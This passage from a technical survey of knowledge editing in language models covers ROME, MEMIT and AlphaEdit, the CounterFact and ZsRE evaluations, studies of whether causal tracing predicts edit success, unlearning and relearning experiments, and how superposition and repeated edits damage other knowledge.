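The role of C is clearer when keys overlap. Suppose k\* = (1, 1), and stored keys use the second entry so heavily that C = [1 0; 0 9]. Then C⁻¹k\* = (1, 1/9), k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 10/9, and the formula gives Δ = r (0.9, 0.1). Most of the change goes into the first column of W, which other keys rarely use. The output for a stored key (0, 1) shifts by 0.1r, compared with 0.5r if C were the identity. The formula keeps the damage to stored keys' outputs as small as an edit to this one matrix allows, but it can't eliminate the damage when keys overlap.

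"Rank-one" means that Δ is the product of one column and one row. In GPT-2 XL, where W is 1,600 by 6,400, the column and row have 8,000 entries in total, but adding their product generally changes all 10.2 million numbers in W. ROME therefore confines an edit to a known matrix but doesn't find a small set of weights that holds the fact. An engineer who keeps the row and column can subtract their product later to undo the edit. The rank-one form also leaves a recognizable trace, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

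### MEMIT: many edits across several layers

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. It stacks the keys of all the new facts as columns of a matrix K₁ and their missing outputs as columns of R, and computes one change for all of them:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number λ (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME and MEMIT have the same goal, but ROME requires each new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT allows small errors on both new and old facts and minimizes their weighted sum. In the Eiffel Tower example with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT's formula gives an output of (0.5, 0.5), halfway between Paris and Rome.

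MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. For the 28-layer model GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. MEMIT finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8, then edits layer 3 to supply one-sixth of the difference from the current vector. It reruns the model to measure what is still missing, edits layer 4 to supply one-fifth of that, and continues until layer 8, where it tries to supply everything that remains. Later edits can therefore make up for some of the shortfall left by earlier ones.

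### The standard tests and the early results

Besides specificity, researchers usually measure an edit's *efficacy* (success on the prompt used for the edit) and *generalization* (success on paraphrases of that prompt).

Meng and colleagues created the dataset CounterFact for the ROME paper. It contains 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, two paraphrases and usually ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is correct. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbourhood prompts might be about the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. The inserted statements are false so that an editing method isn't credited with facts the model had already learned.

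An edit counts as effective on CounterFact if the model afterwards gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The same test applies to paraphrased prompts, while a neighbourhood prompt counts as a success if the true answer is still more probable. These criteria are lenient because a third answer may be more probable than both, and a model that ranked the two answers at random would score about 50%. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three measures, so one low score reduces it sharply.

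The other common dataset, ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is older and consists of questions with true answers. The right answer must be the model's top prediction. Each record has only one unrelated fact, chosen at random, which is a weak test of specificity. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after, whichever editor Meng and colleagues used.

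The CounterFact results from the two 2022 papers, in percent, made the case for locate-then-edit:

| Setting | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit, GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| | Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
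| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| 10,000 edits, GPT-J | None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| | ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Fine-tuning could always insert the new answer, but it either gave that answer for neighbouring subjects too or failed to give it for paraphrased prompts. ROME was the first method to do well on both. After 10,000 edits, ROME's scores were no better than chance, while MEMIT lost about ten points of specificity. Fine-tuning's scores in the table overstate how well it worked at this scale, because the model's text had become highly repetitive.

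Some edits had sensible consequences that nobody had specified. After ROME moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that its surroundings included Loch Lomond. Other edits changed too much. When ROME made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so an engineer has to edit both.

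### The method in the editors of 2025 and 2026

These experiments used models that are small and old by current standards, and few researchers would now propose ROME as a maintenance tool. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) used it as a baseline for 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. Only 15% of ROME's edits still held at the end, and the model kept 1% of its answers to unrelated prompts. KLOD, a form of fine-tuning that penalizes changes to the rest of the model's predictions, scored 99.7% and 45% on the same measures. The comparison puts ROME at a disadvantage because ROME makes its edits one by one, while KLOD trains on all 3,000 together. Like ROME, KLOD updates only the second MLP matrix of a single layer, but it does not use ROME's formula.

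MEMIT's formula is still widely used. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen descendants, including AlphaEdit, which restricts the update further to protect old knowledge. The paper's own editor keeps MEMIT's layers and formula but changes the target vector. It penalizes the absolute size of every entry in the change, which pushes most entries towards zero so that different edits overlap less. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also finds a target vector and then solves for parameters that produce it, but those parameters are in a lookup table instead of an MLP layer.

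The original method has a weakness because it takes its key at the last token of the subject. GPT models process text from left to right, so the key for "The Space Needle" is computed before the model reaches the words that show whether the question is about the tower's city, height or architect. The key therefore identifies the subject but not the relation, and only the choice of target vector can keep the other relations intact. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this often fails. After ROME or MEMIT changed the next Olympic host city to Los Angeles, the model tended to answer "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Olympics as well. CounterFact had largely hidden the problem because its neighbourhood prompts change the subject and keep the relation. Pan and colleagues returned to selecting individual neurons, this time by how strongly each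 one pushes the output towards the old answer, and reported much better specificity.

Tests have become stricter in other ways. Chen and colleagues require the edited model to produce the exact new answer when it generates text freely. To measure specificity, they compare the model's entire output distribution before and after the edit, since an edit can shift many probabilities without changing which of two answers is more likely. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) examines this problem using locate-then-edit methods, which all contain an explicit term to protect other knowledge.

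The locating step has become optional. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, skipped causal tracing and ran ROME at the default layer of the software package EasyEdit. Even in the original work, Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts to choose one layer, the 18th, and used it for every edit to GPT-2 XL. Hase and colleagues found that a fact's own trace hardly predicts where its edit will succeed, which suggests that skipping the trace for each fact does little harm.

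## Whether knowing the location improves the edit

Locate-then-edit assumes that the best way to change a fact is to edit the weights that store it. This assumption can be tested. If layer 6 stores one fact and layer 18 stores another, an edit at layer 6 should work better on the first fact than on the second.

### Predicting edit success from causal tracing

Hase and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-J, using 652 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly. ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J in layers 4 to 9 (3 to 8 in the MEMIT paper, which numbers layers from zero). Causal tracing located many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

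For each fact, Hase and colleagues ran ROME separately at nine of the 28 layers, including the first, the last and ROME's default, layer 6. They scored an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95. They also rescaled the tracing effect, so that 1 means that restoring five neighbouring MLP layers brought back all the probability that the noise had removed.

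At layer 6, the correlation between the two numbers was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing had located there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to see what predicted the rewrite score across all the edits. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance, and the choice of layer alone explained 94.7%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised that figure to 94.8%.

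The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at layer 28. When nearly every edit succeeds, no measure of location can predict much. Tracing did little better on measures where the choice of layer left more variance unexplained. For paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 points. For neighbouring subjects, which test specificity, tracing added 0.5 points. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for the ZsRE questions, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

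Hase and colleagues found that tracing added only 0.2 points even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They looked at these facts separately to test a possible defense of locate-then-edit, that facts are so spread out that an edit at any layer hits part of the fact.

The best layer to edit depends on which kind of damage the engineer wants to avoid. Hase and colleagues sampled descriptions of each subject from the original model, using prompts such as "Paris is a", and measured how much an edit raised the model's perplexity on those descriptions. Editing later layers was generally better by this measure, while editing earlier layers was mostly better by the other measures.

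### Four other editing tasks

Inserting a false answer may be the wrong task for this test, since the new answer could override the old one. Knowing where a fact is stored might help more with erasing or strengthening it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the task. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", whose true answer is Spain. The last two columns show the variance in the rewrite score that the tracing effect explained beyond the choice of layer, in percentage points.

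| Task | What the edit makes the model do | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the usual task) | Answer "Sweden" | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer it gave when noise garbled the subject | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | Give "Spain" a lower probability | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | Give "Spain" a higher probability | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" although noise garbles the subject | 0.3 | 3.2 |

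Fact Forcing with fine-tuning shows the clearest link between location and edit success. Fact Amplification also raises the probability of the true answer, so the noise added to the subject must account for most of the difference between the two tasks. A Fact Forcing edit must restore the right answer despite that noise, just as restoring a layer does in causal tracing. Even so, the link is weak, and there is no practical need for a model that can recognize universities through random noise.

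Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to, which would let an edit at one layer override five or ten others. Causal tracing was still useful for drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, but it locates activations that carry a fact rather than the best weights to change.

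These experiments used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, and they measured only the edited models' answers. The Fact Erasure result therefore shows that location hardly predicts how much an edit lowers the probability of "Spain", but it does not show whether the fact could come back later.

### Successful edits at random locations

Researchers also reason in the opposite direction, treating a successful edit as evidence of where a model stores information. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch examined a case where this evidence looked very strong. Earlier researchers had used probes to find 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca, that seemed to represent whether an answer was true. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads made the model's answers more truthful.

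At first the 16 heads looked special. Wang and Veitch applied the same procedure to 16 random sets of 16 heads, and those sets did much worse, often having no visible effect. But the procedure computes its vectors from the same activations that the probes used to choose the heads, so it may produce poor vectors for other heads. A fair comparison would use the best possible change at each site.

To find that change, Wang and Veitch trained it on pairs of true and false answers to the same question, rewarding the model for favouring the true one. For one layer, the trained change has the form

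new output = old output + (a · o) Σ W_h b_h

where o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, W_h is the matrix that carries head h's output into the running vector, and a and b_h are the trained vectors. Setting b_h to zero for every head outside the chosen set confines the change to that set.

With these trained changes, the 16 probed heads did about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads. But random sets of 16 often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were sufficient on their own. None of the five had a high probing accuracy. (A one-head edit is a little less narrow than it sounds, because its strength, a · o, can depend on every head in the layer.)

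This shows that a behaviour isn't necessarily stored where an edit to it works, although it is easy to infer that from Dai and colleagues' experiments on knowledge neurons and Meng and colleagues' experiments with ROME. A successful edit shows that the behaviour can be edited at that site. Showing anything more requires evidence that edits there work better than edits to other sites of the same size, or that the behaviour fails without the site. Truthfulness might still depend on the probed heads in some other sense, since they kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers rather than the answers it writes.

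The experiment is only indirect evidence about maintaining weights. Wang and Veitch searched for each change as a rank-one weight update, but they confined its effect to the outputs of particular heads. They compared places to intervene in the model's activations rather than sets of weights an engineer might rewrite. Truthfulness is also a much broader target than the location of one university.

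### Single facts and broad capabilities

Knowledge neurons have a similar problem. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the scoring method of Dai and colleagues to grammar and found neurons for grammatical patterns. Changing the neurons usually shifted the model's probabilities without changing its top answer. Because the method finds a few influential neurons for grammar as well as for facts, finding such neurons does not show that they store facts.

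In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods give consistent results. They took 1,000 facts from CounterFact, wrote five versions of each prompt, and located the fact in GPT-J separately for each version. A method that finds where the model stores a fact should give the same location when the prompt is reworded. Yet the knowledge neurons for two versions of a prompt overlapped by only 37.3% on average, and the top three layers from causal tracing by 32.7%. For a third method, which looks for chains of connected components, the overlap was 7.2%.

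Doubling the activations of the located knowledge neurons raised the probability of the right answer for 85% of facts, compared with 72% for random neurons. Setting the located neurons to zero lowered that probability for 72% of facts, compared with 83% for random neurons.

Huang and colleagues conclude that capabilities can be localized but individual facts cannot. To locate a capability, they averaged each neuron's score over a whole dataset, such as the school math problems in GSM8K, and kept the neurons with extreme averages. These made up between 0.08% and 0.28% of MLP neurons, depending on the model and dataset. In Llama 2 7B, the neurons they found using two halves of GSM8K overlapped by 96.4%.

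That comparison favours capabilities, because an average over hundreds of examples is steadier than a score from one prompt, regardless of what the neurons do. A high overlap could also mean that the method selects neurons that matter for nearly all text. The paper's ablations suggest that this is part of the explanation. Zeroing the neurons located with GSM8K lowered accuracy on an emotion-labelling task by 16 points, slightly more than zeroing the neurons located with the emotion data did. The GSM8K neurons therefore fail the exclusivity test for modules. The ablation could not show any harm to mathematics, because the model's accuracy on GSM8K was already zero.

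Training the located neurons still worked better than training random ones. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned only the located neurons, about 0.15% of the parameters, the model averaged 42.1% on three tasks after ten passes through the data. It averaged 24.4% when they fine-tuned the same number of random neurons instead. When they set the located neurons to zero and trained everything else, it averaged 40.5%, so the rest of the network could nearly make up for losing them. For capabilities, then, knowing the location can help an engineer who can train only a few parameters, even when the capability does not depend on that location alone.

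The negative conclusion about facts is too strong. The experiments show only that three methods give unstable results. A better method might still find stable sites for some facts, though the unit might have to be a direction or a combination of layers instead of a neuron.

### Writing where little is stored

If the aim is to add a skill without disturbing a model's other abilities, the best weights to change may be the ones that matter least. TaLoS, a 2025 fine-tuning method, works on this principle. It belongs to research on task arithmetic, in which an engineer subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights to get a "task vector". Adding the vector to the original model should add the skill learned in fine-tuning, and subtracting it should weaken that skill. Vectors can interfere with each other when an engineer adds several to the same model.

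The TaLoS paper found that pretrained models contain parameters whose gradients stay small across many tasks. Fine-tuning only those parameters produced task vectors that interfered less with one another, and adding or subtracting these vectors worked better than with earlier methods. TaLoS therefore selects parameters with low sensitivity, while a method such as knowledge neurons selects neurons with high influence on the answer.

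This fits the distinction between containment and exclusivity, because adding a skill to existing weights requires only that other functions barely use them. Small gradients across many tasks are better evidence of that than a small gradient on one task, though still imperfect. The approach is less useful for removing something the model learned in pretraining, because what it learned may depend on the sensitive weights that TaLoS does not update.

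### Location and durable removal

The best evidence that location matters comes from studies that try to recover the old knowledge after an edit. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing often finds the wrong part of the mechanism. In their account, which resembles that of Meng and colleagues, MLP layers look up facts about a subject and later components extract the one needed for the answer. Tracing methods that measure only the final output tend to select the extraction components. An edit there can stop the model from giving the old answer but leave the fact in the running vector, where the model can still retrieve it by another route.

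Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of site in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One task was to change which sport the model says each of 16 or 64 athletes plays, with football, baseball and basketball as the options. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the running vector and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned either these layers or the components they had found by causal tracing. In most of the comparisons, including this one, they allowed the same number of trainable parameters at each site. They also used random components as another baseline.

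Guo and colleagues then tested the edited models on multiple-choice questions, a format the edit had not used. Models edited at the lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often. They also retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the information the edits were meant to remove when the edits were at causal-tracing sites, but only about 20% when they were at the lookup layers.

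These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit changes the model's answer. Guo and colleagues measured whether the old answer could still be recovered, which matters more for removal. They used the same lookup layers for every athlete instead of looking for a separate site for each, so their result supports choosing a good region for a type of fact but provides little evidence about tracing each fact.

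The evidence on relearning comes from only this one task. In the other tasks, the old answers came back either too easily or hardly at all, regardless of where the edit was made. Guo and colleagues also report that probes recovered the old sport less accurately after edits at the lookup layers. This is weaker support, because probes were also used to select those layers.

Both studies had to infer where the facts were. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) instead chose the locations in advance. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could update only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three formed the retain set.

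They then applied existing unlearning methods and checked which weights had changed. They measured the probability that a random weight from the target set shows more sign of the update than a random weight from outside it, so random guessing would score 0.5. SimNPO, the best existing method at suppressing email addresses in the smaller model, scored only 0.515 because it changed the weights almost indiscriminately. OracleGrad, a simple method that was given the correct location, scored 0.915.

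Boglioni and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on other people's details and counted how many forgotten people's details leaked at least once in 200 attempts. OracleGrad's models leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO's did equally well at resisting leaks of numerical details such as phone numbers. The two methods also used different training objectives, so the gap for email addresses can't be credited to location alone. Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that confining updates to the true storage region did not always improve the balance between forgetting and retaining.

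Another experiment with known locations gave evidence against the premise that knowing a fact's location improves the edit. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) inserted 36 synthetic facts through known sets of parameters and tested a score for locating them. The score was very accurate, reaching 0.981 on the same scale, where guessing gives 0.5. But updating the set that held the fact gave the better result for only 17 of the 36. Low-rank adapters gave the better result for 35, so the type of update seems to have mattered more than the fact's location.

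Qian and colleagues propose choosing parameters by the predicted effect of the update. Their main experiments treat each column of W₂, the value vector of one neuron, as a candidate g and give it the score

s(g) = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted gain in forgetting if only g changes. R and P are the predicted damage to the retain set and to other protected behaviour, N is the predicted change in neutral behaviour, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The predictions come from products of gradients, like the estimate of interference between two tasks. Suppose one neuron has F = 10, R = 8, P = 0 and N = 1, and another has F = 6, R = 1, P = 2 and N = 1. Ignoring ε, the first scores 2 and the second scores 4, so the second is the better choice, even though changing the first would do more to erase the fact.

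The ranking also depends on the unlearning objective. For two closely related objectives, the selected sets shared only about a quarter of their members. The model stores a fact in the same place whatever the objective, so where a fact is stored can't alone determine the best place to intervene. In tests on a dataset of facts to forget, the full method, which sometimes revises its selection during training, beat other ways of choosing parameters in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several margins were close to zero. With a third objective, several competing methods did better.

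### Layers for different kinds of learning

Location can also matter when teaching a model material it has not yet stored. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B five kinds of new material, with low-rank adapters in early, middle, late or all layers. They measured whether the model learned the material, whether it could use it in new contexts (transfer), and whether it left it out in similar contexts where it did not apply (a form of specificity).

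Early layers were well suited to new words for existing concepts. Adapters there learned 97.2% of the material, nearly as much as adapters in all layers, and raised specificity from 39.7% to 68.0%, but transfer fell by 44 points. For new facts, transfer was 20.4% with adapters in early layers, 63.1% in late layers and 82.0% in all layers. For rules about when to take an action, late layers were slightly better at learning the action, while middle layers were 22 points better at withholding it when the rule did not apply. Middle layers were also the best single region for transferring causal rules and multi-step procedures.

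Adapters in all layers have more parameters, which could explain some of these differences. Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the comparison with roughly equal parameter counts, by raising the rank of the local adapters or lowering that of the full set, and the main patterns mostly remained. Late layers were better than early layers for transferring facts in all five models they tested. But the choice of model explained more of the variation in the overall profiles (34%) than the kind of material did (25%), so an engineer can't assume that the layers that work well in one model will work well in another.

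The preference for late layers in Ramnauth and Scassellati's study differs from ROME and MEMIT, which edit early to middle layers, so these results don't give a single answer about where facts belong. The tasks also differ, because Ramnauth and Scassellati teach new facts with adapters, while ROME and MEMIT overwrite old facts with a calculated change. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not measure where the models already stored information, and they explicitly do not treat their results as evidence of separate modules. Their study supports choosing layers by trial for each kind of update.

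### What a fair test of location requires

To show that locating a fact helps, a study has to separate the value of the *match* between fact and site from the general quality of the site. Let S_f be the site that a method finds for fact f, and let J(f, S) be the final score of an edit to f at site S. The study can then give each fact the site found for some other fact, g, and compute

benefit of the match = average of [J(f, S_f) − J(f, S_g)]

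Suppose that edits at layer 6 score 0.9 for every fact and edits at layer 18 score 0.7. A localization method assigns one fact to layer 6 and another to layer 18. Editing each fact at its assigned layer gives an average score of 0.8. Swapping the layers gives the same average, so matching facts to layers does not improve the edits. Using layer 6 for both facts gives 0.9. A study therefore also needs to compare the located sites with the best single site for all facts, chosen on a separate set of facts, and with random sites of the same size.

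The edits must otherwise be alike. Qian and colleagues hold the objective, optimizer, training batches, parameter budget and evaluation fixed when they compare sites. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) similarly compares three conditions for image classes that use the same amount of computation but select weights differently. Identical settings can still be unfair. Wang and Veitch needed a learning rate 20 times higher for one head than for all heads, so each site needs its own tuning, with equal effort. Their first comparison also shows how a weak editing method can make an ordinary site look special.

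J should include specificity, new question formats and resistance to relearning, because a score based only on the model's immediate answer would miss most of the difference that Guo and colleagues found. For immediate answers, the regressions of Hase and colleagues approximate the swap test, and they show almost no benefit from matching the edit to the fact's location. For durable removal, Guo and colleagues showed that editing one region can work better than editing another for a whole group of athletes, but they did not test whether each athlete's fact has its own best site.

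## Why changing one fact disturbs others

The weights in every layer are used for many facts at once, so choosing a better layer would not stop an edit from disturbing other facts. Part of the damage follows from geometry.

### More features than dimensions

A vector with 4,096 entries allows at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model has to represent far more people, places and words than that. Superposition is the proposal that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving features overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this with very small networks. One network had to encode five features of differing importance in two dimensions and then recover them. It represented only the two most important features when many were active at once, but all five when features were rarely active.

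Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Give them unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), k₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network computes each feature's value by taking the dot product of the current vector with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only feature 1 is active, the vector is (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Setting the negative results to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are active together, the vector is (1/2, √3/2), and each of them gets a value of 1/2 instead of 1. If all three are active, their vectors cancel and all three values are 0.

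Suppose each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. Whenever feature 1 is active, the other two are both inactive with probability 0.99², or about 98%, so the network saves a dimension and rarely makes a mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. This is awkward for maintenance, because facts about particular people are rare, and they are also what engineers most want to edit one at a time.

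The example also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. If the two coordinates are two neurons, the first responds to feature 1 and, with the opposite sign, to features 2 and 3. Switching it off erases feature 1 and shortens the other two vectors to 87% of their length. Switching off the second neuron leaves feature 1 intact but turns features 2 and 3 into the same vector, (−1/2, 0). Although each feature has an exact direction, both neurons respond to more than one feature, which researchers call being polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that some neurons in real models do match single features, but that this seems rare in large language models.

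### Editing one of three overlapping keys

Now let the same three vectors be keys for three facts in an MLP layer's second matrix, W. For these keys KKᵀ is 1.5 times the identity, so ROME's formula reduces to Δ = r k₁ᵀ, where r is the change that the engineer wants in the output for k₁. The outputs for the three keys then change by

Δk₁ = r, Δk₂ = (k₁ · k₂) r = −r/2, Δk₃ = (k₁ · k₃) r = −r/2

If r moves the output for the Eiffel Tower from Paris towards Rome, the outputs for the other two facts each move half as far in the opposite direction, towards Paris and away from Rome. This is harmless if the second fact is about the Louvre, but it weakens the answer if the fact is about the Colosseum.

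No other change to W would avoid this disturbance. The three keys add up to zero, so every matrix Δ with Δk₁ = r also satisfies Δk₂ + Δk₃ = −r. An engineer can keep the output for k₂ unchanged, but then the output for k₃ shifts by −r. ROME splits the shift evenly between the two, which gives the smallest total squared change, ½‖r‖², compared with ‖r‖² when only k₃'s output shifts.

When the network reads features, setting negative values to zero removes most of the interference. The layer has no similar step after W, so it adds the unwanted −r/2 directly to the running vector. Later layers may still absorb small errors, which would explain why a single edit often seems harmless.

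Real keys have many more dimensions. GPT-2 XL's have 6,400, and two random unit vectors with that many dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±1/80. One edit would then move another fact's output by about 1.25% of the size of r. If the errors from T edits point in random directions, their combined size is about √(T/6,400) times that of r, which is 12.5% after 100 edits and 100% after 6,400.

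Simple editors fail much sooner than this estimate suggests, probably in part because real keys overlap more than random ones. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) compared keys taken at the subject of a sentence with those taken at the last word of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". After 300 edits to Llama 3 8B, an editor that used subject keys succeeded on 96.8% of them. With last-word keys, it succeeded on 54.7% after 300 edits and on none after 2,000.

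### Several routes to one answer

Besides overlap, in which one set of weights serves many facts, a network can have several sets of weights that serve the same fact. Suppose "Italy" has a score of 2 after "Paris is located in", and layers 10 and 20 each add 3 to the score of "France". If a researcher garbles the subject and then restores only layer 10's contribution, the right answer returns because 3 is more than 2, so layer 10 passes the causal test. But if the researcher switches off layer 10 in the normal run, layer 20 still adds 3 and the answer is still "France", which means layer 10 can produce the fact without containing it.

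Redundancy also makes edits more disruptive. To change the answer at layer 10, an engineer must add enough in favour of "Italy" to outweigh layer 20's contribution as well. This requires a larger r, and the damage to overlapping keys grows in proportion to r. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* argues that a single update rarely blocks every path to a fact, so forgetting in a network is closer to suppression than to deletion. The essay reports no measurements, but Guo and colleagues found that retraining partly restored athletes' old sports, which fits this description.

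A causal test can also mislead because a component may be necessary for a function without holding anything specific to it. In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) switched off ten neurons in Llama 2 7B that were important for both biology and chemistry questions. Accuracy on college biology fell from 37.5% to 4.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because the damaged model often produced brackets and stray symbols instead of a letter. Switching off ten neurons that had seemed specific to a biology task lowered accuracy by only about two points.

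The output suggests that the ten general neurons help the model produce any sensible text. This is a simpler explanation than the one Liu, Sun and colleagues give, that a small set of neurons holds the model's knowledge. A model may need certain neurons to produce an answer even if they don't store the knowledge behind it. The small effect of the biology neurons suggests that most of the model's knowledge of biology is stored elsewhere or can reach the output by another route.

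### Damage from long sequences of edits

Maintaining a model requires editing it repeatedly. In *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of forgetting that this can cause. New edits can overwrite earlier ones, and the accumulated changes can damage abilities that nobody meant to edit.

Both happen quickly when an engineer makes the edits one at a time. In tests by Liu, Sun and colleagues on Llama 3 8B with ZsRE questions, ROME succeeded on 96% of the first ten edits and MEMIT on 98%. After 100 edits, success had fallen to 10% for ROME and 6% for MEMIT, with specificity at 3% and 1%. By then, ordinary fine-tuning had destroyed the model's ability to solve math and programming problems. *HiEdit* (2026) found that after 5,000 edits with existing methods, the first 500 scored worse on efficacy, generalization and specificity.

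Making edits in batches helps, because the editor can find one weight change that fits every fact in the batch. Making 2,000 edits in batches of 100 changes the weights only 20 times. Even so, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that MEMIT's success rate on Llama 3 8B was only 65.7% after such a sequence, where chance is about 50%. On GPT-J it was 98.6%, so some models tolerate many more edits than others.

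One precaution that takes little computation is to store information about the keys of earlier edits. MEMIT's formula already protects ordinary knowledge through the matrix C₀. A history-aware version adds kkᵀ to C₀ for the key k of every earlier edit, to protect the outputs for those keys too. Liu, Liu and Li tested this precaution in their editor, BetaEdit, over 2,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B. The success rate was 95.6% with the history term and zero without it.

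The history term also preserved general ability, although it covers only the edited facts. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 59.8% with the term and 10.0% without it. Liu, Liu and Li attribute this to a smaller total change to the weights. Edits with overlapping keys tend to push the matrix in the same directions repeatedly, and the history term makes each new edit avoid directions that earlier ones have used. They prove that this reduces the total change, provided that the edits do not oppose each other. Two edits about the same subject can break that condition, and a maintainer who updates a person's record every year would make many such edits.

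Overlapping keys cause some of the damage, but Jeong and colleagues attribute other damage to the loss function. They tested two more fine-tuning methods, LocFT-BF and OVERTONE, which, like KLOD, train on all 3,000 CounterFact edits together. These two methods inserted 99.8% of the new answers into Llama 3 8B but kept fewer than 2% of its answers to unrelated prompts. The loss, −log p, falls when training raises the score of the new answer or lowers the scores of all the others, and it does nothing to preserve the proportions among those other scores. KLOD penalizes changes in these proportions and kept 45% of the unrelated answers, but its new facts carried over to paraphrases in 47% of cases, compared with 56–58% for the other two methods.

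### AlphaEdit: writing in unused directions

MEMIT balances success on new facts against damage to old knowledge, while Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit to prevent that damage. If the columns of K₀ are the keys of the knowledge to preserve, the outputs for those keys stay the same exactly when the weight change multiplied by K₀ is zero. Gradient projection imposes this condition during training, and AlphaEdit imposes it on a calculated edit.

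The first step is to find the directions that no preserved key uses. If u is an eigenvector of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero, then

0 = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = ‖K₀ᵀu‖²

so u is at right angles to every preserved key. These vectors span what Fang and colleagues call the null space of K₀. With an orthonormal set of them as the columns of U, the matrix P = UUᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the null space and removes the rest. Since PK₀ = 0, any change of the form ΔP leaves the preserved outputs alone:

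(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

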